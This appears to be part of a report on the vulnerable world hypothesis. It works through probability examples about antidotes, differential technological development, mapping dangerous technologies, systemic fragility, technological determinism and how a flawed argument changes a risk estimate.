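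Urn models that treat draws as independent leave out the possibility that one invention makes a later one safer. The essayist who raised this objection in defence of Enlightenment values expects every black ball to have at least one antidote. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could each defeat a bioterrorist, and living farther apart would reduce the losses from "easy nukes". The essayist concludes that broad, fast research is safer because it finds the antidotes sooner.

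Bostrom accepts part of this, describing vulnerabilities that open and close. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to make nuclear bombs. It closes when protection becomes affordable, or when civilisation falls back so far that nobody can make the bombs, though even then it may stay open if people still have old ones. But he thinks there may be no possible defence against some technologies, perhaps including nuclear weapons, and that these would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

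An antidote in the urn gives only limited protection, because it may be drawn too late. Suppose that technologies arrive in random order and that a black ball destroys civilisation unless its antidote has already come. With one black ball and one antidote, the chance of survival is 50%. With five black balls, each with its own antidote, it is 1/2^5, or about 3%. A single antidote that worked against all five, as much better global governance might, would raise the chance to about 17%, because it would have to come first of the six and is equally likely to take any place in the order. If one black ball has nine possible antidotes, the chance that at least one arrives in time is 90%.

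The argument for broad research is that when people draw several balls at once, an antidote may come out together with its black ball. But with 100 balls in the urn and ten drawn at a time, the two come out together only 9% of the time, which raises the chance of survival from 50% to just 55%.

Speed matters more if the danger is a state risk, one that continues for as long as people have the technology. Suppose a technology brings a 5% risk of destruction each year until its antidote arrives 20 years later. The chance of surviving those 20 years is 36%. Research at ten times the speed would shorten the wait to two years and raise the chance of survival to 90%.

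A commenter on the essay objects that a defence has to be deployed as well as invented. An attacker may need to succeed only once, while a vaccine or a shelter has to reach people everywhere. If deployment takes five years however fast the research goes, the two figures fall to 28% and 70%. The essayist replies that relative costs decide the matter, and that a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. The essayist adds that an antidote should by definition be cheap and powerful enough to counter its black ball. The argument works with that definition, but the definition makes it much harder to believe that every black ball has an antidote.

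Bostrom would rather change the order in which technologies arrive than the overall speed of development. His approach, which he calls *differential technological development*, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In the example with a 20-year gap, delaying the dangerous technology by one year while the antidote stays on schedule raises the chance of survival from 36% to 38%. He points out that even a month could matter when the risk continues until defences are ready. This approach requires some idea of which technologies are dangerous before anyone has them.

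### Whether people can see what they are drawing

In the original urn model, nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it, and Bostrom admits that differential development makes no sense there. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colours and joining some of them with elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others along. He would also make the urn long and narrow, because some technologies have to come before others, and replace the one careful hand with "a throng of scuffling prospectors" seeking gold and glory.

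The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, wants to find the black balls while they are still in the urn and leave them there. He proposes a map of possible technologies like the "tech trees" in computer games, which show what a player must discover before each invention becomes available. Bostrom's three features of the semi-anarchic condition concern what happens after an invention arrives, but Ćirković thinks it makes more sense to act earlier, by changing the direction of research.

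Ćirković writes that finding one faulty part among tens of thousands looks hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars. A good mechanic does it daily without knowing every part in detail, because he has a rough picture of what each group of parts does and which tend to fail. Ćirković believes that people can form a similar picture of technology, because engineers develop, test and improve it in steps that they can explain in terms of neighbouring technologies. A small field, exploratory engineering, tries to work out which future techniques are compatible with known physics.

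The obvious objection to mapping the space is that it is far too complicated, and that an invention nobody has predicted is probably only weakly connected to present knowledge. Ćirković answers with a list of failed pronouncements. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and in 1949 John von Neumann concluded that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković grants that these failures don't show the mapping is possible, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. However, the list also supports the sceptics, because it shows brilliant people misjudging what technology could do, and the map would depend on people like them judging it correctly.

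Nielsen gives an even less encouraging example. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. He said the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives." Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, likewise doubt that anyone can reliably tell, years or decades before technologies exist, which ones will be riskier.

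Dangers are easier to map when they are only a step or two away. Scientists already know that separating uranium isotopes with lasers could make bomb material cheaper to produce, and Bostrom advises against working on it. Even good advice like this can fail when many groups decide separately whether to follow it. If 20 research groups each have a 10% chance of deciding that a dangerous-looking project is worth the risk, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 88%. The essayist adds that law-abiding companies, which wanted laser enrichment for power stations, are the most likely to obey a ban on it.

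The understanding that lets people avoid a danger also lets them search for it, as in Nielsen's ice-nine example. Suppose one design in a thousand is a black ball. Someone who tries a hundred designs at random has a 10% chance of hitting one. If they know enough to search only the most dangerous tenth of the designs, which contains all the black balls, the chance rises to 63%.

A map would therefore help both sides. Suppose that 1% of technologies are black balls, and that the map flags 90% of these but also 10% of the harmless ones. With blind draws, the chance of surviving a hundred of them is 37%. If everybody avoids the flagged technologies, the chance rises to 89%. If one draw in twenty comes from people who use the map to look for flagged technologies, while everybody else avoids them, the chance is 59%. Once those people make 11% of the draws, the map no longer improves the chance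 of survival, because flagged technologies make up 11% of the urn and blind draws would pick them just as often.

There is some evidence that warnings attract people to dangerous technologies. The weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a nuclear bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. But he disclosed enough in the interview for the physicist Peter Zimmerman to work out a design, though plutonium remained hard to get. Nielsen also thinks that early warnings about AI inspired several founders of the leading AI companies. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself raise the risk by generating dangerous information.

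A public map seems most useful for technologies that need large laboratories and have well-meaning developers, and least useful for cheap recipes that a single malicious person could follow. Purposeful search also weakens the evidence from humanity's safe record, because a long run of safe inventions by people looking for useful things is little guide to what people looking for weapons will find.

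### Collapse without a black ball

Even if we could identify every black ball in the urn, we would miss a danger that no single technology creates. Manheim proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilisation will become so fragile that a shock large enough to bring it down is almost certain, even if every invention is harmless on its own.

The basic arithmetic is simple. If a system needs all of its parts, and part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, then

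chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ)

If a system needs 20 parts, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 18%. With 200 parts it is 87%. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from the neighbours. A modern one may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers, and so may every other farm in the region. Backups help a great deal if they fail independently. Giving each of the 200 parts its own backup, with the same 1% failure rate, reduces the chance of losing both a part and its backup from 87% to 2%. A second copy of the same software doesn't protect against a bug that both copies share.

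Manheim says when the hypothesis would be wrong. Single systems will keep growing more fragile only if three conditions hold. New technology in at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, must keep trading resilience for efficiency. Resources must stay scarce enough that robustness remains expensive. Weaknesses must be hard enough to spot that some failures come as a surprise.

Fragile systems lead to a general collapse only under three further conditions. People must be unable to return to simpler systems, for example because the old equipment and skills are gone. Failures must be rare enough that systems become far too complex to maintain or replace before one happens. And failures must either spread from system to system or hit many systems at once through a shared weak point.

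The evidence for shared weak points is fairly good. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Research on several industries found that 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain. But the paint shortage came nowhere near threatening civilisation, and Manheim says the risk is probably not critical yet.

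The most surprising condition is the one about rare failures, which *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018) explains. Small failures prompt people to look for weaknesses and pay for repairs. If firms prevent most small failures, systems keep growing more complex without that scrutiny, and the eventual failure is larger. Manheim calls this hidden build-up a "complexity overhang."

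A toy model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that after each failure engineers repair every weakness, and that the damage the next failure would do then doubles every ten years. A failure 100 times as large as one that strikes straight after repairs requires a quiet period of 66 years. If failures strike at random, such large ones happen this often:

| Average time between failures | Average time between failures at least 100 times as large |
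|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 million years |
| 20 years | 550 years |
| 50 years | 190 years |
| 1,000 years | 1,100 years |

Moderate success at preventing failures is the most dangerous, and large failures become rare again only when prevention is nearly perfect. Manheim expects moderate success, since a firm can lose no more than its own existence and so has little reason to pay for the safety of everyone who depends on it. The model exaggerates the danger, because in it damage can grow without limit and nobody looks for weaknesses in quiet times. Manheim accepts that computer simulations may make hidden weaknesses easier to find, and that engineers have made computer networks robust by design, at least against the faults they expected.

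This affects the argument from missing smaller catastrophes, because a long period without small disasters is reassuring for a single danger with a constant risk, but in a system that accumulates weakness it could mean that the next failure will be very large. Better policing would not help much, since such a failure doesn't require anyone to intend harm. However, the 2018 paper concedes that some self-sufficient group would probably survive a near-complete collapse of the food supply, unless fighting over what was left made things worse. The hypothesis is therefore a better argument for devastation in Bostrom's sense than for extinction.

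### Hazards that depend on the rest of the world

Each ball in the urn has a fixed colour, but the hazard of a real technology depends on who has it and what else they have. Nielsen's imagined planet of magnesium sand is an example. Fire is a grey ball on Earth, where the ground does not burn and people have fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws, but it would be a black ball on the magnesium planet. Even carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, would feed the fire there, because burning magnesium is hot enough to split it and release oxygen. Nielsen made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, so the planet may not be physically possible, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis is really about whole combinations of technologies and institutions, and whether civilisation is likely to pass through one in which catastrophe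 is almost inevitable.

Long-run survival depends on whether the hazard changes from one technology to the next. With a constant hazard of 5% per technology, the chance of surviving for ever is zero. A commenter on Bostrom's paper suggests that some white balls make the balls still in the urn less dangerous, as a century of medicine has done for pandemics. Suppose the hazard starts at 5% and each draw lowers the hazard of all later draws by a tenth. Then the chance of surviving for ever is 60%. If each draw lowers it by only a fiftieth, the chance is 8%. If hazards rise with each draw, as they would if Manheim is right, destruction is eventually certain.

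Cremer and Kemp raise a more basic objection, that much of the research on existential risk assumes *technological determinism*, the belief that technology advances along a path that people cannot alter. They cite Bostrom's earlier conjecture that, unless technological development stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. If dangerous inventions are inevitable, there is little reason to study the political and economic forces that produce them, and Cremer and Kemp think the field has neglected those forces. They also notice that its researchers are more willing to halt dangerous work in biology than in AI, and they suspect that people sometimes claim a technology can't be stopped because they want it.

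Cremer and Kemp offer weather modification as a counterexample. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then prohibited the hostile use of such techniques, and they report that it seems to have curtailed further research.

Bostrom's paper appeared two years before Cremer and Kemp's, but it contains a good answer to the charge that determinism makes choices pointless. Even if people were bound to develop every possible technology, he writes, the timing would still matter, because a protective technology could come before the danger it protects against, and a dangerous one could arrive in a more capable society. He considers a halt to all technological development unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe, but he favours giving up particular lines of research such as bioweapons.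 This does not answer Cremer and Kemp's question of why governments should find it easier to speed up and slow down many connected technologies across the world than to ban a few.

One treaty is too little evidence to tell how often bans would work. Weather modification on a military scale takes the resources of a state, and Sandberg's review found that bans work best in such cases. But even an unreliable ban changes the calculations that assumed civilisation would draw every ball. In the earlier urn of nine harmless balls and one with a hazard of 50%, the chance of survival was 50% because the bad ball was certain to be drawn. If a treaty has a 40% chance of keeping that ball in the urn permanently, the chance of survival rises to 70%.

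### When the calculation itself is wrong

All these corrections concern known simplifications. A model may also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most for very small risks. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

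P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*)P(¬*A*)

where ¬*A* means that the argument is flawed. Their example assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and, if there is one, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Here is that example with three others:

| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
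|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 81% |

Allowing for a possible flaw in the model hardly changes a moderate probability estimate, but it lowers a very high one. It raises a tiny estimate, such as one in a billion, because almost any other probability is larger.

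The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The Castle Bravo physicists also knew that the stakes were high, but their bomb was more than twice as powerful as they had calculated.

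The safety case for an American particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, is closer to the subject. Some people feared that the collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying stars, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument had ignored that only survivors keep records. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, though by Thomas's reasoning even the correction is open to dispute.

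Independent arguments are the best remedy. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the overall risk in the first row of the table falls to about 2 in a billion. But if one flaw in ten undermines both arguments, the risk falls only to about 1 in 10 million.

The formula also applies to the numbers earlier in this report. Grilo's median estimate for extinction through war was 1 in 16 trillion per year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that curves fitted to past wars do not describe modern ones, and that the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000 per year. The overall risk is then about one in a million per year, or 16 million times the estimate. The formula can also lower an estimate. RobertHarling's highest figure for a black ball in the next century was 90%. Someone who thinks his method has a 50% chance of being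 unsound, and would otherwise put the risk at 5%, should lower the 90% figure to about 48%.

These corrections depend on how large the risk is if the argument is flawed, which hardly anyone knows how to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.
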